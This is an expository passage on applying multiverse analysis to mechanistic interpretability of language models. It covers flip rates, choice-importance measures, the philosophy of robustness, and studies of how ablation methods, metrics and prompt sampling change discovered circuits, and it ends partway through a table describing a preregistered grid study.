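Some choices apply only when certain others have been made. Mahale's grid has seven ablation methods and four kinds of corrupted prompt, but two of the methods never use a corrupted prompt. Pairing every method with every kind of prompt would give 28 combinations, six of them exact duplicates. Mahale instead varied the corrupted prompt only for the five methods that use one, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Other combinations may run but not make sense, and Short and colleagues recommend listing these too, with the reason for leaving each one out.

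The researcher should then preregister the list, the claim map and the planned summaries before running every specification. Some specifications will crash or return no circuit. Mahale's protocol requires reporting the failure rate for each level of each axis, because a metric that often fails has less influence on the pooled result than the researcher planned.

### Twelve invented specifications

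Suppose the researcher runs three ablations, two metrics and two prompt templates on the invented model, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. The function returns these bands:

| Ablation | Logit difference, template A | Logit difference, template B | Probability, template A | Probability, template B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Early | Early | Early | Middle |
| Mean | Late | Late | Late | Late |
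| Resample | Late | Late | Late | Middle |

"Late" appears seven times, "early" three times and "middle" twice. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that give the most common answer, here 7/12, or 0.58. The flip rate *F* is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different answers. With *N* specifications, of which *n*<sub>c</sub> give answer *c*,

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

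The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. In the example it is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (12 × 11) = 50/132, so *F* = 0.62.

The maximum flip rate depends on how many answers the function can return. With *k* answers and a large multiverse, it is 1 − 1/*k*, or 0.67 for three bands. It is slightly higher in a small multiverse, such as 0.73 for 12 specifications split evenly among three bands. The invented result is therefore close to the maximum. A flip rate of 0.45 would be nearly as bad as possible for a yes-or-no claim but moderate for a claim with nine possible answers.

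To find out how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one choice, the researcher compares only specifications that share it. Let *F*<sub>g</sub> be the flip rate inside group *g*, and *w*<sub>g</sub> the number of pairs in that group. The within-group flip rate is the weighted average

$$F_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g w_g F_g}{\sum_g w_g}$$

Grouping by ablation gives three groups of four. The flip rate is 0.5 under zero ablation, 0 under mean ablation and 0.5 under resample ablation. The groups are the same size, so the within-group flip rate is the average of these three rates, 0.33. About half of the original disagreement disappears once everyone uses the same ablation.

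Suppose the researcher decides that zero ablation answers a different question and drops it. Eight specifications remain, seven of which return "late". The flip rate falls to 0.25 and the modal share rises to 0.88. Mahale proposes that a claim a company files with a regulator should pass if its modal share is at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With *α* at 0.20, dropping zero ablation changes the invented claim's result from a fail to a pass.

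A second researcher could object that mean and resample ablation remove nearly the same information, so including both counts one method twice. Dropping mean ablation and keeping zero ablation leaves three results of "early", three of "late" and two of "middle". The flip rate is now 0.75, and no single answer is the most common.

No new experiment was run between these three results, and each list has a reasonable argument behind it. The person who chooses the list therefore has much of the influence that the person choosing a single analysis used to have. As Rohrer and colleagues put it, "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse". But the choice is now visible. A reader who sees all 12 results can put zero ablation back in a minute, whereas a reader of an ordinary paper would never learn that anyone had tried it.

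Pooling objects of different sizes causes another problem. In a circuit search, the researcher usually sets a cut-off and the procedure determines how many connections survive, so circuit size is an outcome and should not be an axis. A circuit large enough to touch every component gets the same description whichever method found it, so a pool with many large circuits can look stable for a trivial reason. Mahale found that pooling across sizes reversed one comparison. The remedy is to also report every pooled figure separately for each size.

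### Finding the choices that matter

The within-group flip rate is the simplest guide to which choice matters. In the invented example, fixing the ablation cuts *F* from 0.62 to 0.33. Fixing either the metric or the template alone gives 0.63, so neither appears to matter.

But the table of results contradicts this. "Middle" appears only when the metric is probability and the template is B, and never under mean ablation. Changing the metric alone changes the answer in two of six cases. The within-group flip rate doesn't show this because most of its pairs also differ in the ablation, which produces far more disagreement than the metric does.

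Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose a measure called DECIDE that works directly from such one-choice comparisons. Call the settings of all the other choices the background. For each background, the researcher measures how much the result varies as one choice changes, and then averages over the backgrounds. This is the choice's total effect. Reversing the order, by averaging over backgrounds first and then measuring the variation between levels, gives its main effect. With *f* for the numerical result, *i* for a level of the choice and *b* for a background, the usual versions are

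$$\text{Total}=\operatorname{mean}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_i f(i,b)\big],\qquad \text{Main}=\operatorname{Var}_i\big[\operatorname{mean}_b f(i,b)\big]$$

Dividing either the main effect or the total effect by the overall variance gives a Sobol' index, a standard tool for finding which inputs drive an engineering model's output. The total effect minus the main effect is the part that depends on how the choice combines with other choices.

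The invented results are labels, so they have no variance, but the share of pairs that disagree can take its place in the total effect:

| Choice | Flip rate when everyone shares this choice | Disagreement when only this choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Metric | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Template | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The first column is useful to a journal that wants to standardise one choice, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether the metric could have changed a result.

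Many researchers instead fit a statistical model that predicts the result from the choices, and treat its coefficients as measures of importance. Rewolinski and colleagues use a small artificial example to show that this can misrank the choices. In their example, three choices with two options each affect a model's accuracy. Switching either of the first two always changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching the third always changes it by 4 points in the same direction. The first two matter more, but a linear regression gives them zero importance because their effects cancel on average. Importance scores from random forests, a more flexible method, also rank the third choice highest.

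Similar problems occur with real data. A regression captured only about half of the variation in the hurricane multiverse. It did better on the fertility survey, where DECIDE also shows the two kinds of influence clearly. For the classification of relationship status, 88% of the total effect is a main effect, so this choice changes the results in much the same way whatever else the researcher decides. For the method of estimating the next period, the main effect is 27% of the total, so most of the method's influence depends on other choices. Predicting results with a model is useful when the full grid is too large to run, but there is little reason to do it for a complete multiverse, which already contains every result.

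DECIDE also handles nested choices. For example, a researcher would compute the importance of the choice among the four kinds of corrupted prompt using only the ablations that need a corrupted prompt, and report what fraction of the multiverse those ablations cover.

The ranking of analysis choices by influence can change with the outcome. In Mahale's grid, the ablation and the corrupted prompts account for most of the variation in circuit size, but the metric has the most influence on the claim. A standards body that studied only circuit size would therefore standardise the ablation and the corrupted prompts instead of the metric.

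Plots help show combinations of choices when there are not too many specifications. For a claim with labels, Mahale orders the answers from most to least common, so that the width of each step in the curve is that answer's share, and marks the choices underneath. With thousands of specifications, such a plot becomes unreadable. According to *IPMAN*, the inventors of the specification curve plotted only 250 of their 1,728 hurricane specifications for this reason. *IPMAN* proposes a decision tree that splits the results by the most influential choices and prunes the rest. For the 12 invented results, the first split would separate zero ablation from the other two ablation methods, and a reader would see where the answer "early" comes from.

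### Why a share is not a probability

A modal share of 0.58 means that 58% of the specifications gave the late layers as the result, not that there is a 58% chance that the late layers carry the behaviour. Rohrer and colleagues call this misreading the "illusion of probability", a term they borrow from a survey of multiverse plots.

The invented example illustrates their objection that a share depends on which variants somebody thought to include. Suppose a colleague adds noise ablation at two strengths, and each strength gives the same results as zero ablation, three "early" and one "middle". The multiverse now has 20 specifications, of which nine give "early" and seven give "late". The most common answer has changed from "late" to "early", although the model is the same and the two additions only repeat the zero-ablation results.

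The share of specifications that support an answer would be the probability of that answer only if exactly one specification were correct and all were equally likely to be correct, which hardly anyone believes. Researchers who want a probability have to choose the weights themselves. For example, giving zero ablation a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each makes "early" the leading answer, at 0.45. Stating the weights lets readers dispute them.

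As in the hurricane study, the specifications are not independent observations, so Mahale computes no p-values across the grid. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole specifications rather than pairs, because each specification belongs to many pairs. These intervals describe uncertainty about this grid and cannot support conclusions about choices outside it.

### When agreement counts as evidence

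Suppose all 12 specifications had given the result "late". Philosophers of science call this kind of agreement robustness and have argued about it for decades. The biologist Richard Levins expressed the optimistic view in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every simplified model is false in some way, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the simplifications probably did not produce it.

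Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, showed that if each of *m* methods misleads with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all mislead with probability *p*<sup>m</sup>. Four methods that each mislead one time in five would all mislead together about once in 600 times. This calculation requires independence. If there is a 5% chance that a bug in shared code misleads every method at once, the risk can't fall below 5%, however many methods the researcher adds. Wimsatt called the resulting false confidence "illusory robustness" and thought that a broad class of scientific errors had this form.

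Orzack and Sober (1993) used this point against Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, they pointed out that Levins required the models to share a core biological assumption, so the models cannot be independent. The objection applies more strongly to a typical interpretability multiverse. The 12 specifications use the same trained model, the same two templates and usually the same software library, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

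Schupbach accepts that independence fails but doubts that tests must be independent for their agreement to count as evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, and then inorganic material, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so they were far from independent, but each was informative because it could have ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. If the motion came from the shape of one plant's pollen, other pollen should have stayed still. If it came from a vital force in living matter, the stone should have stayed still. On this account, a new test adds support when the favoured explanation predicts the same result again and a surviving rival predicts a different one.

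The same reasoning can expose an artefact. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures that biologists named mesosomes. Biologists concluded that these were artefacts because they appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways. Taking more pictures of samples prepared in the same way would have kept seeming to confirm that the structures were real.

An interpretability researcher can use this to decide which axes are worth their cost:

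| Rival explanation of "late layers" | Test that could eliminate it |
|---|---|
| The wording of the templates | New templates with a different sentence structure |
| The particular averages used in mean ablation | Resample ablation |
| A bug in the software | A separate implementation |
| An accident of this training run | The same architecture trained again from another random start |

A fifth random sample of prompts from the same template rules out almost nothing, though it is the easiest way to add specifications. A multiverse of 12 specifications that covers all four rival explanations is better evidence than one of 12,000 that covers only the first.

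Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is among theoretical models rather than experiments. Ablation is an experiment on a real network, which puts it closer to Brown's case, though the replacement value is still an artificial assumption. The distinction in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* is probably more useful here. Getting the same result after replacing one doubtful assumption justifies somewhat more confidence, whether or not the methods are independent, but high confidence in absolute terms requires showing that the result does not depend on any of the false assumptions. Twelve agreeing specifications can support a modest increase in confidence, but a flaw common to all of them would leave the claim false.

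Disagreement deserves the same attention. The last step in Wimsatt's procedure for robustness analysis is to explain any failures to agree, and Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that a fragile result can be at least as valuable as a robust one. In the invented example, zero ablation points to the early layers and mean ablation to the late ones. Perhaps the early layers prepare the model to produce a name and the late ones select which name. The researcher can test this by zero-ablating the early layers and checking whether the model stops producing names or produces the wrong one.

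## Studies that change one choice or resample the prompts

Before anyone ran a full multiverse analysis on a neural network, several groups took a known interpretability result, varied one analysis choice or drew new prompts, and checked whether the result changed. Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic study of this kind in 2023, on activation patching.

### Corruption methods and metrics

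They compared two common ways to corrupt a prompt: adding random noise to the key words, and swapping words, which turns "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". They first tested a claim by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who had used noise to argue that language models recall facts mainly in early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Eiffel Tower").

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small. Importance peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly vanished with word swaps. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, depending on how many layers they patched together. However, swaps gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

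The metric affected the other half of the claim, the part about the last token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token and divided them by the effects at the subject's middle tokens, so a ratio above 1 supports the claim:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, which gives 1.74. If they had kept the noise but measured logit difference, they would have found the middle tokens more important.

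Meng and colleagues had also patched several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The peak from joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the peak from the summed effects. Zhang and Nanda suspect that neighbouring layers work together. If so, the joint result holds for the group of layers and may not hold for any single layer.

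For the IOI circuit, they patched one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but each combination of corruption and metric missed some. The circuit has two "negative name movers", heads that push the model away from the right name. Using logit difference, they detected both with either kind of corruption. Using probability, they detected both with noise but only one with word swaps.

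After a swap, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, but detection required a drop of 0.027. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, so a harmful head can lower it further. A researcher who compared the two metrics using only noise would have concluded that they agree about these heads.

Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps and logit difference, partly because noise seems to break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give "Mary" 58% of their attention. Under noise, the two names get similar shares, 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers away from "John" repairs the output fully after a word swap, but only about halfway after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, noise is a worse method for this question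 and does not belong in the same multiverse as word swaps.

### The IOI circuit's 87% under other ablations

A year later, Miller and colleagues instead recommended no single method. They describe an ablation test by six settings: the unit, the kind of component, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction, and whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it. Even the most similar of the seven published studies they compared differed in one setting. For example, one ablated single connections while another ablated whole paths through the network.

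They then repeated the faithfulness test behind the IOI circuit's 87%. That test had spared the circuit's heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues varied it in several ways:

| Change to the original test | Faithfulness of the same circuit |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
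| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more reference prompts | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first in the prompt instead of second | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the overall averages | Much higher |

The first row is the hardest to reconcile with the original result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions tests their hypothesis more directly than their own test did. A score above 100% means the circuit alone gives "Mary" a wider margin than the full model does. The connections outside the circuit, taken together, must therefore reduce that margin, and the circuit doesn't include this effect.

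An invented example shows how much the last row can matter. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4, 4 and 0.1 on three prompts, and the circuit alone does so by 3, 3 and 1. The totals are 8.1 and 7, so the circuit recovers 86% by Wang and colleagues' method. Averaging the separate percentages for each prompt, which are 75%, 75% and 1,000%, gives 383%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

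Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model. The researchers who found it had ablated whole heads, replacing their outputs with resampled activations. If they had ablated connections instead, they would probably have trusted the circuit less with resampled activations and more with average activations.

The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy falls to about a third, which is chance. With resample ablation, the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the model outputs that sport and accuracy falls to zero. The circuit on its own also scores zero. Its discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed a complete circuit, so this result does not refute them.

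For the IOI circuit, the drop from mean to resample ablation is statistically significant for ablated heads but not for ablated connections. This does not show that the replacement value matters only for heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns against this kind of inference. In that study, an effect was significant under resample ablation but not under two other ablations, yet a direct comparison of the methods showed no difference that survived correction for multiple tests.

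### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so we can't tell from a change in the score which method is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied a model with a known circuit, compiled with Tracr. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer that runs the program exactly. Their example, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

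The compiled model needs only one MLP block and one attention head in the following layer. A connection runs directly from the input to that head, which uses only the position of each letter from it. Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Zero ablation deletes the positions and the head stops working, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the activation with one from another string, but the position information stays the same. The head works as before, so the connection can be left out.

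This difference had already distorted one evaluation. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods on the model. All three used resample ablation but were scored against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so they seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit for resample ablation and applied every method to connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

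A multiverse analysis with just these two ablations would have a flip rate of 1, the maximum, for the claim that the connection belongs to the circuit. But somebody wrote this model's program, so nothing about the model is uncertain. The flip rate would reflect only that the two ablations test different questions.

### Whether each question has its own ablation

A critic of multiverse analysis could argue from this example that every clearly stated question has one correct ablation. In the IOI task, the researcher would use zero ablation to include the components that produce a name at all, and mean ablation to leave them out. On this view, pooling the two is a sign that the researcher has not decided what to ask, and adding more specifications will not help.

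Miller and colleagues accept a good part of this. They write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", and that a circuit specified as connections needs a test that ablates connections. But they also think that other choices often have no clearly correct answer. Going through the choices one at a time gives a mixed result:

| Choice | Does a clear question settle it? |
|---|---|
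| Zero or mean ablation | Yes. It depends on whether the circuit should include what all the prompts share. |
| Heads or connections; token positions | Yes. The test should match the way the researcher specified the circuit. |
| Which words to corrupt | Mostly. It fixes which information the experiment traces. |
| Mean or resample ablation | Partly. Both keep what the prompts share, but resampling also adds evidence for a wrong answer. |
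| Order of averaging | Not as researchers usually put the question. "Does the circuit do the task?" fits both orders. |
| Size of the reference set | No. A larger set estimates the same average better, so the limit is a matter of cost. |
| Sample of prompts; cut-off for detecting a head | No. |

The row about which words to corrupt comes from Zhang and Nanda. When they corrupted the second "John", most of their methods missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method found all three, because that experiment traced the names themselves.

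The critic is therefore right about the most dramatic disagreements, which should not be pooled. But answering the critic's question still leaves several choices open, and some of them change the score considerably. Faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily with the size of the reference set, so the published 87% depends partly on Wang and colleagues' choice of about seven reference prompts per template, a number that no question about GPT-2 small requires. A researcher can fix the choices that the question settles and run a multiverse analysis over the rest.

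Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose instead to settle the choice of replacement value by always using the constant that harms the model's performance least. They argue that if two ablations both remove all of a component's information about the particular input, but one damages performance more, the extra damage cannot come from losing that information, since the other ablation removes it too. This is a good argument for using the method to measure how much the model depends on a component's information about each prompt. The method does not help identify which components make the model produce a name at all, because the chosen constant can still carry the information that a name comes next.

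Researchers also sometimes use zero and mean ablation to answer the same question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures circuits with zero ablation and reruns its main experiments with mean ablation to check robustness. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a small hobby project, zero-ablating one head in a Google model reduced the activity of a dictionary feature by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The author had half finished a write-up of the first result as a clean circuit before trying mean ablation.

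### Sampling noise and estimator error

A researcher who has fixed every setting still has to choose prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in a survey. Automatic methods score every connection on every prompt, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. For a connection *e*, a clean prompt *x* and a corrupted prompt *x′*, the score is

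$$S_e(x,x') = Y(x;\, e \leftarrow x') - Y(x)$$

Here *Y*(*x*) is the model's result on the clean prompt, such as its logit difference, and *Y*(*x*; *e* ← *x′*) is the same measure after connection *e* receives its activation from the corrupted prompt. The researcher wants the average of *S*<sub>e</sub> over all prompts of the relevant kind but has only the average over a sample, and usually an approximate one.

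Méloux and colleagues computed the exact scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean, so connections really do matter more on some prompts than on others. That variation alone should not make a circuit unstable, because averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. The instability arises in the last step, where the method applies a cutoff to a long list of connections, and those near the cutoff can fall on either side of it.

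Exact scores also take too much compute for routine use. Each score takes two runs of the model, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers instead use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the slope of the output at that point. This is only an approximation, because the output is a curved function and EAP treats it as a straight line. A popular refinement, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts. In GPT-2 small, basic EAP pushed the standard deviation above the mean for many connections, so estimator error added to the real differences between prompts.

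*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether a small number of exact scores can correct the fast scores from attribution patching with an acceptable amount of computation. The paper points out that even accurate scores describe connections one at a time and do not guarantee a faithful circuit when the researcher ablates many connections together.

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much the final circuits change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta, on three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a year with a later one. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts with replacement, so each sample repeats some prompts and omits others. They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard overlap,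 the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| How the prompts changed | Mean overlap, all tasks | Mean overlap without subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. Resampling the same prompts changes the circuits far more than rewording them does, a surprising result that is even more surprising in this column. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, but individual connections vary with the sample.

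Another explanation is that the bootstrap experiment apparently started from much worse circuits. In the base version of Llama on the IOI task, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, while the paraphrase circuits did so on only 16%. Resampling cannot explain the high error rate, because a circuit found with the same method and no resampling disagreed with the full model on 65%. A search that has not found the mechanism will probably also return an unstable list of connections. The 0.56 is therefore a reason to distrust these circuits, but weak evidence that sampling noise does more harm than rewording.

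### Changing the method on fixed prompts

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the method. For the instruction-tuned Llama, they ran seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.07 on IOI, 0.09 on greater-than and 0.53 on subject–verb agreement.

The lowest overlaps are between very small circuits. In the IOI case, the two circuits have nine and six connections and share just one, for an overlap of 1/14, or 0.07. All seven IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so this is mostly disagreement among circuits that do not work. The greater-than case is more troubling because both circuits disagree with the full model on only about 20% of prompts, so a researcher looking at faithfulness alone would have no reason to prefer either.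 These circuits have 10 and 28 connections and share three, though the difference in size means their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

Noise ablation also requires choosing a noise strength. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the strength from 0.01 to 5 and found that the circuits changed with it, with their overlap varying most at around 0.2. They note that each strength tests the effect of a different size of disturbance, so some of the change in circuits again comes from changing the question.

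They mainly recommend that researchers routinely report stability. As a tentative minimum, they propose calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes. Its mean overlap is 1.00, and its circuit appears to consist of a single connection.

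A fixed overlap threshold lets large circuits change more connections than small ones. A circuit of six connections that replaces one has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and fails, while a circuit of 100 connections can replace ten and pass with 0.82. It would be more useful to report the circuit's size and error rate alongside its overlap.

Other results fall on both sides of the bar. *CircuitKIT* describes the EAP family as giving "highly stable circuits across data resamples", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.56. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 for circuits that separate living from non-living things, but from three runs rather than 100. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which turns circuits into steering vectors, found an overlap between two samples of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want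 to hear. The vectors hardly changed, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The method averages over many features, so the particular connections the search returned matter little. Low overlap is a bigger problem for identifying the parts of a mechanism than for steering the model.

Two proposals build stability into the search for circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data set. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the analysis under a family of settings and counts how often each connection survives, which separates core connections from those that depend on the settings. This is close to a multiverse analysis and, as its author acknowledges, has the same limitation that the counts depend on which settings are included.

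### A better estimator and the problem of wording

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) divide this instability into three kinds and reach a different conclusion for each about how much better tools could remove. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when a researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is the change when the sentence templates differ. Sample-wise variance is the spread in one circuit's faithfulness across many prompts.

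They can reduce the first kind. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in *K* small steps, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that happened in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

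Here *a*<sub>k</sub> is the activation at step *k*, and *g*<sub>k</sub> is the slope of the output with respect to it. In an example from the paper's proof, one component's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the slope is 1, then 0, then 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. A second component rises by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so its effect is 1, which EAP-IG computes correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first component above the second, although the second has the larger effect. CEAP gives the true effects, 0.67 and 1.

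They tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models and the same three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 prompts each. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-IG's or more, so some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured is probably estimator error that engineers can remove. CEAP improved repeatability, but its circuits were not consistently more faithful.

Wu and colleagues consider rephrasing variance much harder to reduce. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the intended verb form 0.12 more probability than the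 other form on this prompt, while the circuit gave it 0.22 less.

They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, because people can express a task in endlessly many ways. That may be too pessimistic, since the verb agrees with the first noun in some of their templates and with the last in others. The model therefore has to use nouns in different positions, and we should expect the circuits to differ somewhat. However, they also found template-dependent circuits on the IOI task, where every template needs the same simple rule.

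This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, although Wu and colleagues and *Certified Circuits* cite an earlier version of that study as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits markedly. Méloux and colleagues find one circuit for a whole data set, and an average over many prompts can stay stable even if it describes no single prompt well. A researcher who wants to claim that a model uses one mechanism for a task should therefore compare templates before averaging over them.

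The third kind, according to Wu and colleagues, is mostly harmless. They found individual prompts where the circuit's error was 20 times the size of the behaviour, but on nearly all of these prompts, the full model had almost no preference. Dividing by a number near zero gives a huge percentage even when the circuit and the model behave alike, as in the invented example with a preference of 0.1. They therefore defend the order of averaging that Wang and colleagues used, which gives such prompts little weight. They also argue that the test should add up scores over all prompts because the search does.

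Their argument makes this choice less arbitrary than it looked and deals well with the extreme scores, but it is less reassuring about ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that is faithful on average can still describe many individual cases poorly.

### Interactions between choices

Bootstrap resampling varies the prompts but holds the method fixed, so a circuit can pass the 0.8 threshold comfortably and still depend on an unreported choice of ablation. Changing one choice at a time shows the effect of each choice only at the settings the researcher held fixed, and several results above depended on those settings. For example, the probability metric did not detect a negative name mover with word swaps but did with noise. In the Python documentation circuit, moving from heads to connections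 would have made the result look worse or better depending on the replacement value.

The greater-than result with an overlap of 0.09 has a similar gap. Its circuit differs from the median circuit in two settings, the rule for averaging scores and the replacement value. Changing only the replacement value gives an overlap of 0.57. Méloux and colleagues did not test a change to the averaging rule alone, so their results cannot show whether it causes the rest of the drop in overlap by itself or only in combination with the change in replacement value.

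They did vary several settings at once in one experiment, on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Across 330 circuits, 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared at least once, and half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. The most common connection, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 92%. These figures give a good impression of the total spread, but they did not work out how much of it came from each choice, so the experiment offers little guidance on which choice to standardise.

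In the example of 48 specifications from four axes, a researcher who starts from one published analysis and changes one choice at a time runs only eight of them. All eight differ from the published analysis by at most one choice, and that analysis may have been unusually favourable. The other 40 each combine two or more changes, and researchers can learn their results only by running them, as Mahale did for a much larger grid on the IOI task.

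## A pre-registered grid of circuit analyses

Mahale's August 2026 study is the most direct application of multiverse analysis to interpretability so far. Mahale crossed seven analysis choices for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, turned every resulting circuit into a short statement, and counted how often two statements differed. In the nearest earlier experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied five settings at once (resampling, averaging, intervention, estimator and pruning). They compared the circuits themselves, whereas Mahale compared the claims a reader would take from them.

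### Statements for a regulator

Mahale set the study in a legal context because disagreement has practical consequences there. If a company gives a regulator an explanation of its AI system, a second analyst with the same system and tools should reach a compatible one, so that the explanation doesn't depend on who wrote it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation. Under *Annex IV*, this must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. *Article 86* gives people seriously affected by certain automated decisions the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role from the organisation that used it, not the company that built it.

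Neither text mentions circuits, and a company could probably describe a system's general logic without them. The details are also unsettled. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027. By October 2026, standards bodies had finished only one technical standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Mahale therefore tested a kind of evidence that companies might one day offer, and the results do not describe any existing filing.

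The claim map, the fixed function that turns a circuit into a statement, has two versions. The version for a person overseeing the system names the band of layers that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late), then the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), then the part of the prompt that matters most. The version for an affected person starts with that part of the prompt. Each version has three levels of detail. Mahale's main results use the overseer's version at the middle level, which gives statements such as "late layers, sparse".

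### The grid and what survived it

All the tools came from AutoCircuit, the software library that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness. In this library, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, of which 31,320 go into attention heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The total is this large because each attention head has three separate inputs, and each can receive information from every component in an earlier layer.

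| Axis | Levels |
|---|---|
| Search objective, the quantity used to score connections | 7 |
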